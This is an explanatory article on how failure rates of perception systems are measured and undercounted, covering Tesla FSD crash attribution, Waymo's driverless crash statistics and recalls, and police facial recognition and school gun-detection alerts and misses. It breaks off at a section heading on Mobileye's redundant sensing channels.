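A third criticism is about how Tesla counts crashes just after a driver takes over. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within the last five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds, and its July request used 15. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds and 870 metres in 30. A short window can miss crashes that began with an FSD error, while a long one can include crashes the driver caused alone. Publishing the count for all three windows would show how much the choice of window affects the total.

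These choices and the missing data from damaged cars probably make FSD look safer than it is. The letter gives no estimate of how much, so a fairer comparison might still show that FSD is safer than an ordinary driver.

It would not settle the question about glare and fog, though. Suppose that 5% of ordinary drivers' crashes happen in such conditions, and that FSD has 85% fewer crashes than they do in clear weather but twice as many in glare and fog. Its total would be

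0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.24

or 76% fewer crashes overall, despite the poor record in glare and fog.

Another post that NHTSA cites claims that Tesla's global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. That is about 200 million miles a day. At an average of 30 mph, the fleet would drive 300 million hours in about six weeks. If no failures occurred in that time, those hours would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. But the figure includes miles driven without FSD, and the calculation works only if somebody detects every failure. Even for the miles with FSD, a low crash rate would reflect both the software and the driver supervising it, a problem that Waymo's driverless fleet avoids.

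## Waymo's driverless fleet: counting failures over many miles

Waymo's driverless taxis offer perhaps the best conditions for counting failures on public roads. Nobody sits in the driver's seat, so no one corrects the software's errors before they become crashes, as a supervising driver can in a Tesla. Waymo also owns every car, so it knows how far each one has driven and on which software, and the cars' sensors record the collisions.

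### Crashes compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's Safety Impact page. About 92 million of those were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

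The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, they weight each district's crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, since an estimated 32% of those are never reported to the police. They count Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault.

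| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% (84% to 97%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Most of the counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from the counts and reflect only chance variation in Waymo's figures, with the figures for human drivers taken as exact.

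Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS), reports that the first comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A later Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. Those figures have barely changed, at 93% and 96%, although the mileage has since grown almost fivefold.

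The exact percentages are open to doubt. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and many old cars. Waymo would also like to compare itself with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how far they drive. The human mileage data are annual averages, so the researchers can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The results also depend heavily on the benchmark because the human rate of injury crashes varies much more between cities than Waymo's does. Waymo's rate runs from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The gap between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore mostly reflects the difference in human rates.

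None of this comes close to removing the difference. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. For Waymo to be no better than the average driver, the estimated injury crash rate for human drivers would have to be more than five times the true rate.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the gap.

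*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, who do similar work. Over about a million miles, Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human benchmark. Its competitor Cruise had far more than the benchmark, so this kind of comparison can evidently produce a bad result for a driverless fleet.

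*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage. If one type of crash falls by more than the average, its share of all crashes must shrink. In Waymo's figures, intersection crashes make up 39% of human drivers' injury crashes and 8% of Waymo's. This comparison can confirm where a fleet does relatively well, but it can't give a crash rate.

### How many miles a death rate needs

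Deaths are too rare for Waymo to report separately. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive before anyone could draw conclusions about their death rate. Their calculation started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The easiest case is a fleet that kills nobody. By the zero-failure calculation, it has to drive

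3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the average. For 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph, that would take about 12.5 years.

If deaths do occur, measuring their rate takes much longer. A count of k deaths varies by about √k through chance, so its 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 × √k on either side. For that margin to be 20% of the count, k has to be about 96, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the average rate.

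Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet that is truly 20% safer than human drivers. Suppose it drives far enough for human drivers to have caused D deaths. The fleet is expected to cause 0.8D, which is 0.2D fewer, with a chance variation of about √(0.8D). To have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence, the gap has to be about 2.49 times the variation:

0.2D = 2.49 × √(0.8D)

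This gives a D of about 124, or 11 billion miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the first of these distances. Three of its crashes caused serious injury or death, so between zero and three were fatal. If none were, the upper bound on the fatality rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, the same as the average human rate. If all three were, it would be about 2.9. Even with no deaths, this distance would have been too short to show that the fleet kills fewer people than average drivers do. The American average is a rough comparison here too, because it includes freeways and country roads.

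The estimate of billions of miles, though, assumes the fleet is only slightly safer than average drivers. If it causes 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough. Average drivers would cause 6.3 deaths over that distance, with a 5% chance of causing two or fewer, while the safer fleet would have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace its total would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

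The fleet's mileage is therefore already enough to show whether it has fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than average drivers on the surface streets of these cities. It isn't yet enough to compare deaths. The data also can't show how the fleet compares in snow, since none of the five cities gets much of it, or on freeways, which the comparison excludes.

### Why the crash rate is not an error rate

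A crash rate is a poor measure of how often the perception component errs. Many crashes involve no error by Waymo's software. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and the count includes these whether the Waymo car hit the other car or was hit by it. And most errors cause no crash, even without a driver to correct them, for example because another sensor detects the object.

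A fleet with a good average can also perform badly in a rare scene. Suppose a Waymo meets a rare scene, such as a person lying in the road at night, once per 100,000 miles. The fleet would meet it 1,000 times in 100 million miles. Even if the fleet never failed, the zero-failure bound would be about 3 failures per 1,000 encounters. Using all 271.3 million miles would lower the bound to about 1.1 per 1,000, but only if somebody checked every encounter.

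Suppose the true probability of a miss is 3 in 1,000. The fleet would then miss a person lying in the road once per 33 million miles, or about eight times so far. If half of those people were injured, that would add four crashes to the 183, which is well within that count's random variation.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. A local television station showed the video, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists media reports as the trigger and this as the only known incident. The agency thought earlier incidents were very likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

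The Austin school district already had cameras on its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally. The news from Atlanta prompted staff to review the recordings, and they found repeated cases of Waymos doing so. Bus drivers had not reported any of them, the district's assistant police chief said, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district soon had 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Atlanta's schools counted six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

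Waymo's monitoring had also detected the problem. In its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company lists an event that field monitoring found on 22 September, but does not say whether it was the one in Atlanta. Its engineers investigated in October because such events had become more frequent, so Waymo must have had some count of its own, which it has not published.

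The only public figure for how often Waymo's cars encounter school buses is a remark by its chief safety officer, quoted by Education Week (2026), that they handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". By mid-January 2026, the number of failures in Austin had reached 24, according to School Transportation News. With Atlanta's six, that makes 30 in roughly 18 school weeks. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000, the failure rate was between 1 in 5,400 and 1 in 1,200 encounters. The real rate was probably higher, because the failures come from two school districts and the encounters from the whole country. The encounters may also include buses that weren't loading.

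The behaviour in the recall caused no collisions, so it added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. When CBS News asked about the buses for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the company replied that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That may well be true, but it doesn't measure how often the cars drive around stopped school buses.

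The Austin district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo declined. It had installed a fix in all its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem. Most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after the fix. If the agency's total includes the 25 or so violations that the two districts had found by the time of the fix, at least as many must have happened after it. Austin had announced only about five of these later violations by mid-January, so the full count must have been well above the public one.

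The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is compatible with NHTSA's finding if the later incidents happened in the winter. It is also evidence of improvement, because Austin alone had recorded about 1.3 violations per school week. At that rate, there would have been about 27 in the 20 or so school weeks from April to early November. With none in that period, the zero-failure bound is 0.15 a week, about a ninth of the old rate.

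But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and issues one. The first event in Waymo's recall filing led to no citation, and a district without cameras on its buses may never issue one. The calculation also assumes that Austin kept checking its recordings as carefully as before, and that Waymo's cars kept meeting as many buses.

### Seeing the bus and deciding to go

According to the recall filing, the car detected the bus but responded incorrectly. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was yielding to a stopped bus, the software could classify the car as being in the way and drive it on to clear the road. Waymo told NHTSA that this happened only after a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions.

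Whether this counts as a perception failure depends on where the perception component ends. If the component reports only objects and their positions, its output about the bus was correct. But if it also predicts what the bus is about to do, it failed by wrongly reporting that the bus was trying to get past. Two analysts could therefore count different numbers of perception failures from the same recordings.

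Waymo's filing also linked only 12 citations to the fault, although Austin had documented 19 cases by then. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman, who has worked on the safety of autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, objects that many of the videos show no visible stop or even slowing, which doesn't fit a car that yields and then drives on. His comparison with human drivers is less convincing. He compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars (12%) with violations by roughly 1% of Austin's drivers, but a taxi that works all day meets far more school buses than a car that is parked for most of it. The comparison should use violations per encounter.

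Difficulty recognising the signals may have been part of the problem. Waymo and the district collected data together on "various light patterns and conditions", according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The best-documented case is in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

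In that case the software had low confidence in its reading of the signals, the car correctly stopped, and a person gave the wrong answer. The incident would count as a failure of the whole service, but hardly as a miss by the perception component. Failure counts for driverless cars can therefore still include human errors.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of stopped school buses each vehicle has encountered, how Waymo learned of each incident, and recordings of what the software perceived and planned. Answers were due in January 2026. In November the agency was still trying to identify what caused the incidents that followed the fix.

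### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

The attribution is clearer in the flood recall. On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

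The car detected the water but made the wrong decision. A perception engineer might still question the word "potentially", because a camera sees the surface of a flood but not its depth, and a firmer warning, such as "half a metre deep", might have stopped the car. But the software was designed so that on faster roads the car might slow down rather than stop after such a warning, which is a fault in the decision.

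The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, two months before the event that led to the recall. The fault had therefore been on the road for four years, and no one had corrected it despite the very large mileage. Floods on fast roads are rare in most of the places where Waymo drove those miles.

Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely, using weather controls and map changes. In the failure-rate sum, this reduces the share of flooded roads among the scenes the cars meet, but not the probability of failure in a flood. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

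A third recall did involve perception failures. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix did not recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove into construction zones. In May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the incidents to wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Because of the "and/or", readers can't tell from the filing how many of the 13 cases were perception failures.

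One of the 13 failures happened on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May, so statistically they are closer to three independent events than to 13.

### New software and new cities

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It reasonably argues that smaller groups would contain too few crashes for statistical tests. Combining the miles works for estimating how much good the service has done so far, but less well for predicting how the current software will behave.

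The school-bus fault appeared after the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles, though earlier versions of the software had apparently handled the same situation better. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September and had replaced it by mid-November. At two million miles a week, that release drove roughly 18 million miles. If it had no serious-injury crashes in that distance, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes would be 0.17 per million miles, only slightly below the human rate of 0.21. Two months of fleet driving is therefore barely enough to show that a release has a lower rate of these crashes than the average human driver. Koopman objects to relying on Waymo's total mileage for the same reason.

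Miles driven on earlier releases still provide some evidence about the current one, because most of the software and the sensors probably stay the same between releases. But the mileage doesn't show which abilities a change has affected. The school-bus fault came from a change to the prediction of other road users, not from an edit to the rules for school buses.

New cities also weaken the evidence, because they change the mix of scenes. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. Average human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo has driven there, and they would have a 15% chance of having none. Any stronger conclusion about Atlanta depends on assuming that results from Phoenix and San Francisco apply there, which seems reasonable for intersections but much less so for thunderstorms. Waymo has also announced an expansion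 to Philadelphia, where it snows, and the published miles provide little evidence about driving in snow.

### Adding prior evidence to the miles

If the current software has driven few miles, an assessor will also want to use other evidence, such as simulations, design reviews and the record of earlier releases. Bayesian inference puts this evidence into a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates, and then updates the prior with the miles driven. But when there are few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that assumptions added only to complete the prior can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

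Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to specify only part of the prior. For example, the assessor might be 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target. Many complete priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the driving data are taken into account.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the rest just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. The confidence that the rate is at most p is then

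θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

As an example, let p be the average human death rate and ε a tenth of it. The miles needed without a death to reach 95% confidence depend strongly on θ:

| Prior confidence in the target (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, while one who starts out 50% confident needs slightly more than the full 275 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a later paper on the method, also compares it with the RAND study.

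If a death occurs, the least favourable prior would place the probability θ on a death rate of zero. One death rules that rate out, so no confidence would be left. The assessor therefore also has to state a rate that no real car could beat. Suppose that rate is one death in 10 billion miles and θ is 90%. After 275 million miles, the confidence would be 99% with no deaths but 62% with one, which is lower than before the driving started.

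The method assumes little, but somebody still has to justify θ, and the value in the first row of the table requires 450 million more miles than the value in the fourth. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, the miles must all come from the same version of the software. Evidence from earlier versions can be used only to justify θ, as grounds for believing that the new release is at least as good as the last one. Waymo's engineers presumably believed that about the release of 20 August 2025.

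## Face recognition and gun detection: alarms that are checked and misses that are not

The Austin school district could count Waymo's violations because its buses already had cameras and staff reviewed the recordings. Some camera systems have a similar check built in. A person looks at the picture before anybody acts on an alarm, so nearly all the false alarms can be counted. But nobody reviews the hours without an alarm, so the misses go uncounted.

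### What London's police count

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, uses live facial recognition to look for wanted people in the street. Cameras film passers-by, and the software scores how closely each face resembles the photographs on a watchlist. If the best score reaches a threshold, an officer in a van gets an alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether colleagues should stop the person. According to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, the watchlist contains about 17,000 people, and most of the photographs come from police custody.

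In the Metropolitan Police's latest annual figures, which cover September 2024 to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces, and officers judged ten alerts to be false. The deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* notes that the force had not published a 2026 edition by November 2026.

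Other official figures differ a little. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts for "last year", and Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports 4.2 million faces. The figures probably cover different periods, but any combination of them gives between 2 and 4 false alerts per million faces.

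The Metropolitan Police also logs individual deployments in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). In the first four deployments of 2026, the software produced 33 alerts, none of them false, from about 61,000 faces. One of the 33 is listed as a "true alert unconfirmed", which presumably means nobody established who the person was. The log has columns for true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but none for misses.

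### Dividing by faces or by alerts

The Met puts its false alert rate at 0.0003%, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. This rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces, so it measures how likely the software is to mistakenly pick out a passer-by. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false instead.

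That requires the total number of alerts, which one can estimate roughly from the arrests. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* points out that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some are on the list because of court-imposed restrictions, for example, and officers let them go after a few questions. If fewer than half of the alerts led to the 962 arrests, there were more than 1,900 alerts, and at most about 0.5% of them were false.

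Two other forces make the difference between the denominators clearer:

| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | Over 3 million | Probably over 1,900 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | About 0.5% or less |
| British Transport Police | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 100% |
| Sussex Police | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

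British Transport Police, which covers the railways, scanned faces at London stations between February and July 2026. The only alert it received was wrong, but it had fewer false alerts per face scanned than the Metropolitan Police.

The share of false alerts depends heavily on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose that a million people pass a camera and 100 of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises 90% of those 100, and it raises one false alert per 10,000 other people. The result is

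correct alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alerts: 999,900 / 10,000 ≈ 100

misses: 100 − 90 = 10

The false alert rate is 0.01% per face, but more than half of the alerts are wrong. If only 10 of the million were on the list, the same software would produce 9 correct alerts and still 100 false ones, so 92% of its alerts would be wrong.

### People who pass unrecognised

The ten missed people in the example walk on, and no record of them exists. The 90 correct alerts don't help to find them, because

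correct alerts = wanted people who pass × share recognised

and the police know only the number on the left. Ninety correct alerts could come from 100 wanted people and a recognition rate of 90%, or from 180 wanted people and a rate of 50%. In the second case, 90 people have slipped through instead of ten, but the log looks the same.

The problem is extreme in the railway trial. The Met's four January deployments produced about one alert per 1,850 faces. At that rate, 500,000 faces would have produced about 270 alerts, but British Transport Police got one. A shorter watchlist, few wanted people using those stations, or software that missed many of them could each explain the difference.

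Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 alerts were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. By the zero-failure calculation, 61 correct alerts out of 61 imply that less than about 5% of alerts are false. They don't limit the share of misses, because software that recognised only one wanted person in ten could have produced the same record.

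A police force that adjusts its face-recognition threshold using its own log may set it too high to find wanted people, because the log shows the drop in false alerts but not the extra misses. A carmaker that relies mainly on complaints about unnecessary braking may likewise set its braking threshold too high.

### Sending known people past the cameras

To count misses, testers must know who walked past the camera. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, arranged this for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The laboratory recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for acting extras, along with some police cadets aged 12 to 18. It took custody-style photographs of the recruits and mixed the recruits into the crowds at five real police deployments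 in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022.

Each volunteer wore a badge with a barcode and walked past the cameras about ten times. Staff scanned the badge after every walk, which gave a record of who had walked past on each of about 4,000 walks. The volunteers were not on the police's own watchlist, because alerts about them would have disrupted the operation. The laboratory instead saved the video and later ran it through NeoFace, the recognition software both forces used, made by the Japanese company NEC. The watchlist for this test contained the volunteers and about 178,000 custody photographs. To count false alerts, the laboratory took the volunteers off the list and ran the video again, so that any alert triggered by a volunteer had to be wrong.

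An estimated 132,000 members of the public also walked towards the cameras during the five deployments. Mansfield had to discard their matches because nobody knew which were correct.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | False alerts in about 4,000 walks | Expected false alerts with a watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 46 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 19 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 10 | 1 in 7,000 |
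| 0.62 | 82% | 2 | Below 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | Below 1 in 25,000 |

The last column assumes that a list with a tenth as many photographs produces a tenth as many false alerts, which is reasonable while false alerts are rare. Changing the settings for finding faces in the video raised recognition at a threshold of 0.60 from 85% to 89%, and Mansfield uses 89% as the main result. But the Met used a threshold of 0.64 in its deployments, according to its 2026 log. At that threshold, the software missed volunteers on 21% of their walks, nearly twice the 11% implied by the main result. The better settings might have caught some of these, but the laboratory did not test those settings at 0.64.

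For false alerts, the volunteer test is much weaker evidence than the Met's log. The test produced none in 4,000 walks, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 14,000 when scaled to a list of 17,000. The log has ten in three million, or 1 in 300,000. Even the test's bound is optimistic, because ten walks by the same person are not ten independent trials. Both false alerts at 0.62 came from one volunteer. Some faces evidently resemble somebody on the list much more than others do, so the software can repeatedly flag the same commuter even when the average rate is low.

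The volunteers provide the only evidence on misses, but even a small test gives a useful estimate because misses are common. If 100 volunteers walked past once each and the software missed 20, the 95% interval for the miss rate would be about 13% to 29%. A police force could run a test of that size regularly.

### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.60, with the better settings, NeoFace recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of white and 86% of Black volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black women, at 83%, compared with 90% for everybody else. Mansfield classes this gap as not statistically significant because, if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 5.1% of the time, just above the conventional limit of 5%. The result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence of equal treatment.

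Age made a clearer difference. The software recognised 84% of volunteers under 21 and 93% of those over 42. Height and crowding probably explain some of this gap, since most of the youngest volunteers were cadets who all came on the busiest day. On that day the software recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm and 77% of shorter ones, presumably because taller people blocked the cameras' view of shorter people.

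The pattern depends on the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of another company's product, Corsight's, on the same footage. At a threshold that police have used (55, on Corsight's own scale), this product also recognised 89% of the volunteers. But this time Black men had the highest rate, at 94%, and white men the lowest, at 86%, again without a statistically significant difference. The two products also differed in which days were difficult. On 7 July, NeoFace recognised 90% and Corsight's software 84%.

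False alerts differed more between groups, though mainly at low thresholds. Black volunteers made 29% of the walks but were 22 of the 33 volunteers who set off a false alert with NeoFace at a threshold of 0.56. With Corsight's software at a threshold of 40 and a watchlist of 180,000, the false alert rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. At 55, only three volunteers had any false alerts, too few to show whether the groups differ.

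In the Met's annual figures, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The claim about significance is hard to accept on these numbers alone. The 95% interval for the underlying share is 44% to 97%, so chance is a plausible explanation only if Black people made up at least 44% of the passers-by, far more than their share of London's population. The Met chooses where to deploy, so the crowds may differ from the city as a whole, and it may have used another comparison.

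### How far volunteers resemble wanted people

Most of the differences between the test and real use made the test easier. The laboratory photographed the volunteers within a day or two of the walks, while a custody picture may be years old. It told them to walk through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones. A wanted person may look down at a phone, or read the warning sign and take another street. All five test days were bright and sunny. However, the laboratory used compressed video, which may have caused the software to miss some matches.

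Conditions matter a great deal even for the same faces. When Mansfield searched for the volunteers using about 4,000 still photographs instead of video, the right person came first every time. That task was also easier because the software only had to rank the right person first and did not have to reach a threshold.

A second volunteer test suggests that the 89% does not hold in every deployment. Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to send 188 actors past its camera vans in Chelmsford during live use. The software identified about half of those on the watchlist, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the threshold as 55, the same as in the laboratory's test.

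Chance can't explain a gap of nearly 40 percentage points. Even if only 50 of the actors had been on the list and each had walked past once, chance would account for about 14 points either way. The software version, the cameras, their position and the computing power available on the day may have differed. The error bar doesn't account for such differences, as is also the case with photograph test sets.

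The Cambridge results, published on 12 March 2026, also showed that the software was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and more likely to recognise men than women, Computer Weekly reported. A wanted person who is Black was therefore more likely to be caught, and the people the cameras missed were disproportionately from other groups. Police could not have learned this from their log, because it contains only the people who were recognised.

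Essex Police resumed its deployments in April 2026. Corsight has since announced 57 arrests and no false matches from 353,000 faces. The laboratory estimated one false alert per 5,700 people for a list of 18,000, a rate that would have produced about 62 false alerts. Perhaps the force uses a shorter list or a higher threshold. If it raised the threshold, it probably also misses more people than before, but the announcement doesn't include the number of misses.

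With a recognition rate from volunteers, one can at least attempt to estimate the Met's misses. If r is the share recognised, then

misses = correct alerts × (1 − r) / r

For 1,900 correct alerts, this gives about 230 misses at a recognition rate of 89%, 500 at 79% and 1,900 at 50%. The 50% rate comes from different software in another county, so the figure based on it is more a caution than an estimate for London. None of the three figures includes wanted people who saw the sign and turned round.

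### A snack packet and a missed gun

Gun-detection software works in much the same way, except that it looks for a type of object instead of particular faces. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Software from the company Omnilert, running on the school's cameras, flagged his empty Doritos packet as a possible gun. Police arrived with weapons drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found no gun.

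According to the school's principal, the district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended, because the software is meant to pass possible threats to people for a quick decision. The county police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

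This incident can be counted as one failure or two. The detection software raised a false alarm, which the reviewers corrected, so a log of alerts would show a cancelled alarm much like any other. The danger came afterwards, when a message didn't reach the right person, and an error rate for the software would not include that second failure.

The opposite error had happened nine months earlier. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fatally shot another student in the cafeteria and then killed himself. The school also had Omnilert's software, which raised no alert about his gun. The school district said that the gun was not visible enough to the cameras, and that the software later reacted to the weapons of police officers who came to the school. For the school this was a miss, although an engineer might call it a gap in camera coverage and not a recognition error,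 just as the face recognition tests exclude people who avoid the camera.

People know about this miss because of the shooting. If a student carries a gun past a camera, the software fails to flag it and no one fires it, the miss goes unnoticed, just as it does when face recognition fails to flag a wanted person on Oxford Street.

Neither incident gives a failure rate, and the statements that followed didn't include one. Estimating the rate of false detections requires the number of alerts that reviewers cancelled and the hours the cameras ran, both of which a school district should be able to get from its own records. To measure misses, the district would have to stage a test, as the National Physical Laboratory did, by having people carry replica guns past the cameras at known times, ideally without frightening anyone.

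Such tests should include the reviewers, because real guns are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a district's cameras produce one false alert a week and film a visible gun once in five years. The reviewers would see about 260 false alerts for every real gun. If the software catches 90% of the guns but the reviewers, used to false alarms, wrongly cancel one real alert in ten, the whole system catches 81%. The log would list the wrongly cancelled alerts as false detections.

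## Mobileye's separate sensing channels: inferring failures from disagreement

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, designs its self-driving cars with two separate sensing channels. One uses only cameras, the other uses only radar and lidar, and each builds its own full description of the scene. An object that one channel misses may show up on the other, so the car could detect some of its own failures while it drives, whereas a police force has to send volunteers past its cameras to find out how many people the cameras miss. Mobileye plans to launch its own robotaxi service with such a system, according to Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

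Mobileye's main argument for two separate channels is that they need far less test driving than a system that merges the data from all its sensors. Whether that is true depends on how often both channels fail at once, and there is little evidence about that.

### Testing the channels one at a time

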